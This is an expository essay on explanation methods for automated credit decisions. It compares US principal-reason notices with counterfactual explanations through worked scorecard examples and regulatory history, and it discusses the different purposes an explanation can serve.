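# Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan on the hidden assumptions of explanation methods, and what makes an explanation fit its purpose

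## Automated decisions and the problem of explaining them

A feature-highlighting explanation accounts for an automated decision by naming only a few of the facts that affected it. A bank that refuses a loan might write that the applicant's income was insufficient for the amount requested, or that it would have approved the loan had the applicant earned $5,000 more. US credit law has required lenders to give statements of the first kind, known as principal reasons, since the 1970s. The second is a counterfactual explanation, a more recent idea from computer science. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argued that either kind helps the person who receives it only if certain assumptions about the model and that person's life hold, and that people who recommend such explanations rarely justify those assumptions.

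### From an application to a decision

The loan applicant is the decision subject, and the lender is the decision maker. The lender wants to predict whether the applicant will repay, using facts it can observe, such as income, length of employment and credit history. Each of these facts is a feature, meaning one input of the model. The lender also has records of earlier borrowers, called the training data, which include the same features and whether each borrower repaid. A learning algorithm searches these records for a rule that connects the features to the outcome, and that rule is the model. In consumer lending, the model usually estimates a probability of default, which Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, define as the likelihood that a borrower defaults within a fixed period.

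To turn a probability into a decision, the decision maker usually treats the estimate as a score and sets a threshold, as Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan describe in the textbook chapter *Classification*. If *x* is the applicant's features, *r(x)* the estimated probability of repayment and *t* the threshold, the lender approves when *r(x)* is greater than *t*.

The best value of *t* depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that lending to someone who defaults costs the lender *L*, and that refusing someone who would have repaid costs it *G* in lost profit. Approval has the lower expected cost when (1 − *r*)*L* is less than *rG*, or equivalently when *r* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *G*). If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is one half. If a default costs nine times as much as a lost customer, the threshold is 0.9, and the lender will refuse an applicant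 whom its own model rates as 85% likely to repay. A refusal therefore means that the score fell below a threshold the lender set to suit its own costs, and the model may still have predicted repayment.

A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a model's decision changes, and it is easiest to see in older credit scoring. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) describe systems that assign points to each fact about an applicant, add them up and decide on the total. Suppose a hypothetical lender gives one point for every $1,000 of annual income and ten for every year in the present job, and approves applicants who reach 70 points. An applicant with an income of $45,000 and two years in her job has 65 points, so the lender refuses her. On a graph of income against years in the job, the combinations worth exactly 70 points form a straight line, which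 is the decision boundary. Under this model, either another $5,000 of income or another six months in her job would bring her up to that line.

### Why the lender does not simply hand over the model

The invented lender could print its whole model in the refusal letter. Real scoring systems were harder to set out in full even before machine learning. Selbst and Barocas repeat an example that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor recorded around 1980, in which the system gave points for time at the present address. An applicant received 39 points for less than six months, 30 for between six months and one year five months, and 27 for between a year and a half and three years five months. She could not get back to 39 until she had lived there for seven and a half years. A short statement of this rule, which covers only one feature, leaves information out, and a complete one would probably overwhelm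 the applicant.

Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that people cannot make sense of them on inspection. Four mathematical properties affect how easy a model is to follow. A linear model is easier to follow than one whose slope keeps changing. A monotonic relationship, which only rises or only falls, is easier than one that changes direction, as the points for residence do. Sudden jumps make a model harder to follow, and so does a large number of features, since nobody can picture a graph in more than three dimensions. In practice, a model is understandable if a person can work through at least part of it in her head and say what it would do with a given input.

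Selbst and Barocas distinguish inscrutability from nonintuitiveness. A rule can be short and clear and still make no sense to anyone. In an example they take from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, a marketer chooses which shoes to advertise to someone based on the fruit that person eats at breakfast. Disclosing this rule would make it no longer inscrutable, but it would still be nonintuitive, because people would know what the model does without being able to tell whether it is reasonable.

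In 2018 Selbst and Barocas thought that most credit models were still simple, probably because the explanation laws had kept them so. For decades lenders had limited themselves to few features and simpler learning methods. That has partly changed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how credit modelling has recently extended from scorecards and other simple algorithms to more complex machine learning. According to Baesens and colleagues, linear and logistic models remain the reference for regulators and industry, but gradient boosting is the standard choice when the aim is a highly accurate scorecard, often with a separate explanation method applied afterwards. Gradient boosting adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The sum of several hundred trees is unreadable, even though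 each tree is readable on its own.

*Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes a credit default model that the digital bank Nubank built on the transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. The model takes in hundreds of a customer's raw transactions at a time, with their amounts, dates and text descriptions. It improved accuracy modestly, by a relative 1.25% on a standard measure of how well a model ranks defaulters above non-defaulters, but the bank put the model into use for all its customers in one market, and it now serves more than 100 million people. Selbst and Barocas had been able to set aside the worry that a model might rely on features with no ordinary meaning, because credit experts built the features by hand and gave them names like "length of employment". When a network extracts its own patterns from a list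 of card payments, the patterns don't come with such names. The Nubank model also uses some conventional features, so a notice could still cite those, but they would be only part of what drove the decision.

Secrecy is the other obstacle, and it would exist even if every model were simple. A firm may claim its scoring method as a trade secret, and the claim holds only while the firm restricts disclosure. Firms also fear that applicants who know the rules will game them by adjusting their figures without becoming better risks. Selbst and Barocas point out that neither motive is specific to machine learning, since people will game any fixed procedure they can see. Still, secrecy and complexity often occur together. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) describe a family of models at the financial company Revolut with between 10 million and one billion parameters, trained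 on 24 billion events from 26 million user records and tested on credit scoring among other tasks. They describe the architecture in some detail but give only relative improvements in performance, because they regard the absolute figures as commercially sensitive.

European law now addresses both obstacles directly. A mobile telephone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It also held that a firm claiming a trade secret must show the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on each side. Member states may not adopt a general rule that denies access whenever a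 trade secret is at stake.

### Explaining a model and explaining one decision

If a decision maker cannot explain the whole model, it can try to explain less. Selbst and Barocas distinguish logic-based explanations, which describe the system's rules in full or in part, from outcome-based explanations, which give the facts that were relevant to one decision without describing the rules. For the invented lender above, the logic is the points for income, the points for employment and the pass mark of 70. An outcome-based explanation of the same refusal might be "length of employment".

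US law follows the outcome-based approach by requiring a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse action notice with its principal reasons. Selbst and Barocas read the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as leaning toward the other approach, because it gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. According to Barocas and colleagues, however, the official body that interpreted European data protection law concluded that the regulation requires, at a minimum, explanations of specific decisions.

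The two kinds of explanation can differ greatly in how useful they are to the applicant. Taylor imagined a scoring system with eight factors and an applicant who misses the pass mark by one point. A better value on any of the eight would have changed the result, so each is in some sense the reason, and the choice of which four to list in a notice is more or less arbitrary. Selbst and Barocas argue that this applicant would learn much more from the logic, namely that eight factors each carried points and she was one point short. An explanation of one case can also mislead, because people tend to generalise from it to cases that look similar, which a complex model may have decided on quite different grounds.

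For complex models, though, outcome-based explanations are often the only ones available. Methods for producing them after the fact mostly change one feature at a time, hold the others fixed and record how much the output changes. They need no access to the model's internal reasoning and work on models of any size. Selbst and Barocas observed that lenders will want these methods most when accuracy requires a very large number of features, which is also when a short list of features is least likely to account for the decision, since each one may have contributed only a little.

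### The paper and its argument

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan examined this kind of explanation in a paper for the 2020 meeting of FAT*, the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Barocas was then at Microsoft Research and Cornell University, Selbst was a legal scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Raghavan was a doctoral student in computer science at Cornell. They coined the term "feature-highlighting explanation" to cover principal reasons and counterfactual explanations, because both point the decision subject to specific features without disclosing the model.

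Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan gave five reasons for the popularity of the approach. The decision maker can make its model as complex as it likes. It does not have to disclose the model, which protects its trade secrets and limits gaming. The decision subject receives something concrete, either a justification or instructions for getting a different result. The firm can automate the writing of explanations. And the explanations appear to comply with the law in both the United States and Europe. Four of these reasons mainly benefit the decision maker, and only the third directly benefits the person refused. On the fifth, the Court of Justice of the European Union has since given counterfactual explanations some support. In the Luxembourg judgment, it suggested that a firm might appropriately tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

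Part of the paper's method comes from *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), in which Selbst, boyd and colleagues define the framing trap as a failure to model the entire system over which a social criterion such as fairness is supposed to hold. Their example is a score that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. The designers may guarantee that, at given thresholds for low, medium and high risk, racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage. But a judge receives the score and decides on release, bail or detention. If judges follow the score only some of the time, the guarantee may be wrong, and if they depart from it in a biased way, it may be useless. The designers wanted the court to treat defendants fairly but checked only the model. Barocas and colleagues apply the idea to explanations, which can describe a model accurately and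 still be of little use to someone who has to act on them outside the model.

They identify four assumptions behind the claim that feature-highlighting explanations are useful:

1. A change in the value of a feature corresponds clearly to an action in the real world.
2. The distribution of values in the training data is enough to put different features, such as income and years of employment, on a common scale.
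3. The explanation can disregard decisions in other parts of the person's life.
4. The model is stable over time, monotonic and limited to two outcomes.

In the second half of the paper, Barocas and colleagues describe three tensions that arise when explanations are repaired where an assumption fails. The first concerns autonomy. To give suitable advice, a decision maker has to judge what is good for the decision subject, and to judge well it must collect more private information about her. The second concerns power, because whoever chooses which features to disclose can choose in their own interest. The third concerns disclosure, because offering people more explanations, or letting them experiment with the model, will eventually reveal the model the firm wanted to keep hidden.

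Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argued that people have to understand the gap between features and actions, and the subjective choices that decision makers use to bridge it, before they can put these explanation techniques to good use. They did not conclude that lenders should stop giving such explanations, and they granted that new technical work could get around some of the difficulties.

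## Principal reasons and counterfactual explanations

Principal reasons come from a consumer protection statute, while counterfactual explanations come from an optimisation problem in computer science. The two methods can point to different features for the same refusal, and so can two lenders who both follow the statute.

### The duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids US lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, marital status and age. It also requires a lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms to give the applicant reasons. Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the Act, sets out the rules for notices. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, maintains the regulation and publishes official interpretations of it, including *Comment for 1002.9*. Once a lender has all the information it normally considers,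 it has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to receive them.

Congress meant the reasons to educate people. The legislative history of the 1976 amendments to the Act, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, gives as examples a short residence in the area, a recent change of job and an already over-extended financial position. Legislators thought an applicant would learn more from such reasons than from hearing only that she did not meet the lender's standards. The regulation, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, likewise bars a lender from replying only that its internal policies led to the refusal or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

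Barocas and colleagues point out that neither the Act nor the regulation precisely defines a principal reason. But the official interpretation requires the reasons a lender gives to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors in that system, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must give the actual reason even if the applicant cannot see how the factor relates to creditworthiness. The interpretation's example is "age of automobile". The law therefore allows rules that are nonintuitive in Selbst and Barocas's sense, as long as the lender discloses the factor.

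The reasons must also come from the part of the process that produced the refusal. Some lenders score an application first and then pass it to a loan officer. If the applicant failed the scoring stage, the lender must cite factors that were scored. If she passed it but the officer turned her down, the lender must cite factors the officer reviewed, even if the scoring system also used them. If one fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

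Notices usually contain up to four reasons. Regulation B sets no number, though the CFPB comments that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that has used a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. Listing those factors does not satisfy ECOA, because they explain the credit score and ECOA requires the principal reasons for the lender's decision.

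The official interpretation describes two ways for lenders with a scoring system to choose the reasons. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and picks the factors on which she fell furthest below it. The average can be that of applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark ("just-passing applicants") or that of all applicants. The CFPB also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either comparison. Barocas and colleagues add that nobody outside the industry can be sure whether firms use these methods.

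Both comparisons require a scorecard that gives each factor its own points. A gradient-boosted model or a neural network has no such points, so a lender that uses one must first work out how much each feature contributed to the score, for example with Shapley values, a technique from game theory.

### The rules in December 2026

For a few years, lenders that used machine learning had more specific guidance. In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular on notices for decisions based on complex algorithms. A second, *Circular 2023-03* (2023), concerned the sample forms attached to Regulation B, which contain a checklist of common reasons such as "length of employment". In it, the CFPB said that a lender using artificial intelligence could not rely on the checklist when the listed reasons did not accurately or specifically identify the lender's own.

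The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It gave three reasons: it would now issue guidance only when guidance was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance; it was cutting back enforcement and so had less need of guidance; and nobody could reasonably have relied on documents that were not binding. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" while its review continued.

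The circulars interpreted an existing duty, so withdrawing them did not remove it. The official interpretation still requires lenders to describe accurately the factors they actually scored. A lender that ticks a box on the sample form for a factor its model did not score still breaches that requirement. The practical change is in enforcement, since the CFPB also announced that it would limit its own enforcement to what statutes require. It noted that other federal agencies and the states have overlapping powers.

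In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B. According to the CFPB's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its discriminatory results even if nobody intended them. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. The summary still lists notification of adverse action among the subjects the regulation covers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, names the same three areas of change in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

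The CFPB's proposed text, printed in corrected form in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), does not amend section 1002.9. One of its comments even relies on that section for lenders' duty to notify people whom they reject as ineligible for a special lending programme. The final rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and adopted the proposal largely as written, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The duty to give principal reasons is therefore the same as before. Fair-housing groups and others have challenged the rule in court over the three areas it changed, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the written arguments will continue until January 2027.

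Some states are adding their own duties. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January 2027 Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan. This is nearly the opposite of a feature-highlighting explanation, because the customer receives all the facts and has to work out which ones mattered.

### The counterfactual as a search

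*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) did much to popularise the idea of explaining a model's decision by a small change in its inputs. Its standard example is an applicant who was refused a loan on an annual income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000. In the general form, a model returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned *p′* if those variables had had other specified values and every other variable had stayed the same. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wanted firms to give such explanations for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not a human had taken part, because they thought the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation.

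Wachter and colleagues took the form of counterfactual explanations from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapted this condition. If someone would stop believing *p* once *q* were false, then *q* explains why she believes *p*, whether or not *q* is a good reason. Their example is a person who trusts a man because he is a Capricorn. His star sign explains the trust, though it has no bearing on whether he deserves it. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation that attributes a loan refusal to low income describes how the model's output depends on its inputs, and it can be true even if income has nothing to do with repaying loans.

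To find a counterfactual, the decision maker solves this problem:

min over *x′*, max over *λ*, of: *λ*(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *x* is the applicant's actual features and *x′* is the features of a hypothetical version of her. The function *f* is the trained model, which the search does not change, so *f*(*x′*) is the hypothetical applicant's score. The target *y′* is the score she needs. The squared difference is zero when the hypothetical applicant scores exactly *y′* and grows as her score moves away from it in either direction. The last term, *d*, measures the distance between the real applicant and the hypothetical one. The weight *λ* sets how much missing the target matters relative to the size of the change. Maximising over *λ* makes the penalty for even a small miss as large as necessary, so the search returns the closest version that reaches the target. In practice,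 Wachter and colleagues solve the problem for a small *λ*, then repeatedly increase it and solve again until the score is close enough to the target.

The search for a counterfactual resembles training in reverse, because it adjusts the data while the model's weights stay fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on fixed data. The same software can do both if the score changes smoothly with the inputs, as it does in a neural network. The output of a set of decision trees changes in steps, so those models need other search methods. A search can also get stuck at a version that is better than similar versions but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. They suggested that the other results could give the applicant a varied set of alternatives.

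For the distance, they proposed as a first choice to take the change in each feature, ignore its sign, divide it by that feature's median absolute deviation, and add up the results:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = sum over features *k* of |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ

The median absolute deviation measures how widely a feature varies in the data. Suppose five applicants earn $30,000, $50,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $200,000. The median income is $60,000, and the five incomes differ from it by $30,000, $10,000, $0, $20,000 and $140,000. The median of those differences, $20,000, is the median absolute deviation. It would stay the same if the richest applicant earned $2 million instead, whereas the standard deviation would increase greatly. Dividing a change in a feature by its median absolute deviation measures the change relative to how much people ordinarily differ on that feature.

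Adding absolute changes instead of squared ones also tends to give sparse solutions, in which only one or two features change. Wachter and colleagues wanted this because a person can understand and remember a change to one feature much more easily than small changes to twenty.

They tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their previous grade average, their entrance exam score and their race. The network had 941 weights, too many to explain one by one. For each student they asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average grade. Some of the first counterfactuals described impossible people. The data recorded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, and one counterfactual had a race of 0.4. When they forced the variable to be either 0 or 1, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white. One black student,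 whom the network placed 0.77 below average, had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. The counterfactual was a white student with a grade average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4.

Counterfactuals can thus provide evidence that a model treats people differently by race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that race may have affected a decision even when a counterfactual leaves race unchanged, because each counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which the output depends.

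The impossible students are a mild case of a problem well known from image recognition, where researchers search for the smallest change to a picture that makes a network mislabel it. Wachter and colleagues observe that such an altered picture is also a counterfactual. The change is often too slight for a person to notice, apparently because the new image lies just outside the range of real photographs. The mathematics alone does not guarantee that the nearest *x′* describes anyone who could exist.

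### One refusal and three answers

A scorecard with three features is enough to compare the explanations. Suppose a lender gives two points for every $1,000 of annual income and ten points for every year in the present job, and deducts one point for every percentage point of credit utilisation (the share of available credit already in use). The pass mark is 100. An applicant who earns $40,000, has been in her job for one year and uses 30% of her credit scores 2 × 40 + 10 × 1 − 30 = 60. She is 40 points short, so the lender refuses her.

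Just-passing applicants have an average income of $45,000, five years in the job and 36% utilisation. All applicants together average $70,000, four years and 25%. Converted into points, the comparisons look like this:

| Factor | Applicant | Just-passing applicants | Her gap | All applicants | Her gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80 | 90 | 10 below | 140 | 60 below |
| Years employed | 10 | 50 | 40 below | 40 | 30 below |
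| Credit utilisation | −30 | −36 | 6 above | −25 | 5 below |
| Total | 60 | 104 | 44 below | 155 | 95 below |

If the lender compares her with just-passing applicants, her largest gap is in employment, where she has 10 points and they average 10 × 5 = 50. Income comes second, with a gap of 2 × (45 − 40) = 10. Utilisation is not a reason, since she uses less of her credit than they do. The notice would list length of employment first and income second.

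If the lender compares her with all applicants, income comes first, with a gap of 2 × (70 − 40) = 60. Employment is second with 10 × (4 − 1) = 30, and utilisation is third with 30 − 25 = 5. The main reason for the refusal is now different, even though the model, the applicant and the decision are the same. Both notices follow methods that the CFPB describes as acceptable.

The two comparisons give different results because they measure her against different people. Just-passing applicants got through on modest incomes because they had been in their jobs for a long time, so her short employment stands out beside theirs. The general pool of applicants earns far more, so there her income stands out. Barocas and colleagues observe that neither method takes the decision boundary as its reference point, and they infer that principal reasons tend to bring out extreme deficiencies more than near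 misses. This inference fits the comparison with all applicants, whose average in this example is 55 points above the pass mark. It fits the comparison with just-passing applicants less well, because they are close to the boundary by definition and here average only 4 points above it.

To find the counterfactual, the lender needs to know how widely each feature varies. Suppose the median absolute deviations are $20,000 for income, two years for employment and 15 percentage points for utilisation. The applicant needs 40 more points. Gaining them through income alone takes 40 ÷ 2 = 20 thousand dollars, a distance of 20 ÷ 20 = 1. Gaining them through employment alone takes 40 ÷ 10 = 4 years, a distance of 4 ÷ 2 = 2. Lowering utilisation alone is not enough, because paying off everything she owes would gain her only 30 points.

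Combining changes does no better than changing income alone, because one unit of distance adds 40 points if the change is in income (2 × 20), but only 20 if it is in employment (10 × 2) and 15 if it is in utilisation (1 × 15). The nearest counterfactual is therefore that the lender would have approved her if she had earned $60,000. This result depends on the spreads. If the spread for employment were five years, the nearest counterfactual would be four more years in the job, at a distance of 0.8.

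With *λ* at 0.0001, the penalty for missing the target score of 100 is so small that the search leaves the applicant unchanged. At 0.001, it raises her income to $53,750 and her score to 87.5. At 0.01, it reaches $59,375 and 98.75 points, and at 0.1, about $59,940 and just under 99.9. Increasing *λ* brings the score as close to 100 as the lender likes, but for any fixed *λ* it stays slightly below. She would still fail at the income the search returns, so the lender has to check the final figure against the model before quoting it.

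The example also shows why adding up absolute changes gives short explanations. If the lender squared each scaled change before adding them up, the nearest version of the applicant would earn about $14,400 more, have nearly nine more months in her job and use four percentage points less of her credit. That explanation is just as correct, but it gives the applicant more to understand and act on.

### What each explanation leaves out

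The applicant who learns only that an income of $60,000 would have been enough does not learn that her short employment put her 40 points behind the people who barely passed. The omission can be more serious. Suppose the lender also deducts 40 points for a bankruptcy, and another applicant earns $40,000, has five years in his job, uses 30% of his credit and once went bankrupt. He too scores 60. He cannot undo the bankruptcy, so a lender that wants to give usable advice may exclude it from the search, which then returns an income of $60,000. The advice is accurate, but the explanation omits that without the bankruptcy he would have had 100 points and received the loan.

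A comparison with applicants who just passed would show that his bankruptcy counted more against him than his income. If one in ten of them has been bankrupt, their average deduction for bankruptcy is 4 points, which puts him 36 points below them on bankruptcy and 10 below on income. Barocas and colleagues make the general point that a counterfactual may give someone helpful advice without telling her which features the model treated as crucial marks against her. Wachter and colleagues were concerned instead that a single counterfactual may involve a fact the person cannot change, even though changing some other fact would have worked. They suggested that offering several different counterfactuals could solve this problem.

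Principal reasons have different gaps. The official interpretation allows a lender to write "length of residence" where it means "too short a period of residence", so the applicant may not even learn in which direction the factor counted. She can often guess, but under the old scorecard that Winnie Taylor recorded, an applicant with two years at her address would probably guess wrong. If the lender cited length of residence, she would naturally assume that she should stay put, when moving would have gained her points in the short term.

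A notice can also leave out how far the applicant fell short. Suppose the first applicant earned $30,000 instead of $40,000, which would give her a score of 40. Compared with applicants who just pass, she would be 40 points behind on employment and 30 behind on income, so employment would be the first reason on the notice. If she then waited until she had five years in the job and nothing else changed, she would have 80 points and the lender would refuse her again, even though the first reason it gave was accurate.

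Both kinds of explanation can omit useful facts. If her income were $40,000 again and she had been in the job for two and a half years, she would score 75. Cutting her credit utilisation from 30% to 5% would raise her score to 100, and someone with savings could do that within weeks. A lender that compared her with applicants who just passed would leave utilisation off the notice, because hers is already better than theirs. The nearest counterfactual would also leave it out, because $12,500 of extra income is a distance of 0.625, while the cut in utilisation is a distance of 1.67.

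### Necessary facts, sufficient facts and comparisons

These gaps follow from what each explanation means, and the logical terms "necessary" and "sufficient" make the difference exact. A fact about an applicant is necessary for a refusal, given everything else about her, if changing that fact would have led to approval. A set of facts is sufficient if the lender would have refused anyone who shared them, whatever their other features.

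A counterfactual explanation identifies a fact that was necessary for the decision. With one year of employment and 30% utilisation, the first applicant could be refused only if her income was below $60,000. Her income of $40,000 was not sufficient for refusal, because a person with the same income and utilisation but five years in the job scores 80 + 50 − 30 = 100 and gets the loan. Her short employment was also necessary for the refusal, since four more years would have reversed the decision.

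Her income and employment were together sufficient for her refusal. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and one year in the job can score at most 90, even with no credit in use, so the lender refuses everyone in that position. Any sufficient set must contain at least one fact from every change that would have reversed the decision. If it contained none of the facts in one of those changes, someone could make that change while leaving the set intact, and the lender would approve a person whom the set was supposed to rule out. Here a change in income alone would reverse the refusal, and so would a change in employment alone, so a sufficient set must include both.

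A lender could state the sufficient set by telling the applicant that, with her present income and employment, it would have refused her at any level of credit utilisation. This would be useful to her, because she would know that paying down a credit card alone would not get her approved. Regulation B does not require such a statement, and the search that Wachter and colleagues designed does not produce one.

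A principal reason, chosen by either of the official methods, is a factor on which the applicant earned fewer points than some group did on average, and the gap is among her largest. Such a factor need not be necessary or sufficient for the refusal. In the comparison with all applicants, utilisation ranks third on her list, so a lender that gives four reasons would include it. Yet no change to utilisation alone would have got her approved, and utilisation is not part of the combination of factors that was sufficient for the refusal. Conversely, for the applicant with two and a half years in her job, utilisation was necessary for the refusal, but the comparison with just-passing applicants leaves it out.

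A lender therefore probably could not meet its duty under Regulation B by sending a single counterfactual, although Barocas and colleagues report that some scholars think counterfactuals would serve the purpose of these notices. A sentence about earning $60,000 names a factor that the model scored, but the official interpretation forbids a lender to leave out any principal reason, and under both of its methods employment has the largest or second-largest gap. The interpretation also requires "the actual reasons for denial" but approves two methods that can identify different reasons. Barocas and colleagues attribute this to legislators and regulators leaving terms open so that others can interpret them later. A formula for principal reasons would suggest more precision than the concept has.

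## The purposes and audiences of an explanation

Two people refused a loan can need different explanations. One wants to know how to get the loan next year, and the other suspects that the lender turned her down because of her age. Whether a principal reason or a counterfactual is a good explanation therefore depends on who is asking and how they plan to use it.

### Six purposes

Wachter and colleagues gave counterfactual explanations three aims: to help a person understand a decision, to give her grounds for contesting it, and to show her what to change. They thought that one explanation might achieve all three. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, treat the aims separately because an explanation that achieves one can fail at another. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, add purposes that matter inside a firm, such as improving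 the model or persuading managers to adopt it. Six purposes bear most directly on decisions about people:

| Purpose | Who asks | The question | What the explanation must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | A decision subject who will apply again | What can I do to get a better decision? | Changes she is able to make, and how large they must be |
| Justification | A decision subject | What did you hold against me? | The factors that weighed most, whether or not she can change them |
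| Correction of errors | A decision subject, or the decision maker's staff | Did you have the right facts? | The values on record for her |
| Contestation | A decision subject and her adviser | Do I have grounds to demand a review? | Evidence that a forbidden factor mattered, or that the model is probably wrong about her |
| Deterrence of discrimination | Regulators, auditors and courts | Does the lender treat some groups worse? | How the lender's criteria work across many applicants |
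| Debugging | Developers | Where does the model go wrong, and why? | Technical detail about the model and its training data |

Correcting an error hardly requires an explanation. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whom a bank refuses because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would expose the mistake if it gave the ratio below which the bank would have approved her, since she could work out that hers is already lower. But it could just as easily involve a longer time in her job, which would tell her nothing about the error. The bank could more simply and reliably show Aisha its record and ask her whether it is right.

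Deterrence works differently, because a lender that must state its reasons has a motive not to act on reasons it could not defend. But a single notice reveals little about discrimination. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Elanor Taylor (2023) observes that judging fairness requires information about how a decision maker applies its criteria across a population. If a lender demands a higher salary from one applicant than from another for the same loan, neither can tell from her own letter. Huang and Grote add that a model may perform equally well for every group and still discriminate against one person, or it may harm a group without harming each of its members.

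Developers want more detail than an applicant could use. According to Martens and colleagues, developers use explanations to choose features, improve the training data and find out why a model goes wrong. But Huang and Grote report that some researchers think explanations serve developers mainly as a sanity check, and that cleaning the data and testing for unfamiliar inputs are more efficient ways to find failures.

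Huang and Grote use "justification" to mean the defence of a whole model. A firm has to show that the model it deploys is reliable and predicts the right thing. A model that accurately predicts what patients will cost, for example, may be a poor guide to which patients need care. Experts have to do that work, and the public can only ask for assurance that they have done it. As Barocas and colleagues use the word, a refused applicant who asks for a justification wants the lender's reasons for refusing her.

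### Information to act on and information a person deserves

Barocas and colleagues connect guidance and justification to two ideas of autonomy. On the instrumental view, information matters because it enables people to act. A person who knows how her choices affect a lender's decision can better pursue her interests. On the moral view, she deserves to know which factors dominated a decision about her, even if she cannot act on them. Counterfactual explanations suit the instrumental view, and principal reasons suit the moral view.

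The two views conflict when a refusal depended on a trait the person cannot change. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh describe a bank that refuses a loan to a 65-year-old woman. She would have received the loan if she had been five to ten years younger, or if she had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year. Age weighed most in the decision, and the counterfactual that changes her age is also nearest to the decision boundary.

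The bank cannot use a single counterfactual both to guide the applicant and to justify its decision. Guidance must leave out her age, because she cannot become younger, but a justification must include it, because it counted most in the decision. Barocas and colleagues worry that an explanation chosen for guidance may also convince people that the outcome depended on factors they could control. The applicant might spend years paying off debt without learning that she had reason to complain.

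The bank could avoid the conflict by sending both statements, if it were willing to admit that it had counted her age against her. The two views also overlap more than the example suggests. Elanor Taylor describes someone who is denied health insurance because of an existing medical condition. He cannot change the condition, but once he knows the reason he can look for a different insurer or vote for changes to the healthcare system. Similarly, the 65-year-old could apply to a bank that gives age less weight. The instrumental view therefore requires more than advice about changing a person's features.

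### An explanation as an answer to a question

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question. On his view, the wording of the question leaves two things open, which Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard discuss in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025). The first is the contrast, since "Why did Adam eat the apple?" could mean why Adam ate it rather than someone else, or why he ate the apple rather than some other food. The second is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of fact counts as an answer. In an example van Fraassen borrowed from Norwood Russell Hanson, a physician might attribute a death on the road to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake, and a town planner to tall shrubs at the bend.

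The two official methods of choosing principal reasons can disagree about the same refusal because they draw different contrasts. One explains why the applicant failed when others just passed, and the other explains how she fell short of applicants in general. These are different questions, so both answers can be correct.

Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, supports much of this picture. People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, expect a few causes selected from many, and adapt explanations to what the listener already believes. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also take from Miller the point that the most helpful cause to mention is often the one that surprises the listener, which may not be the most powerful one. An applicant who already knows that her income is low may learn more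 from hearing about her short employment.

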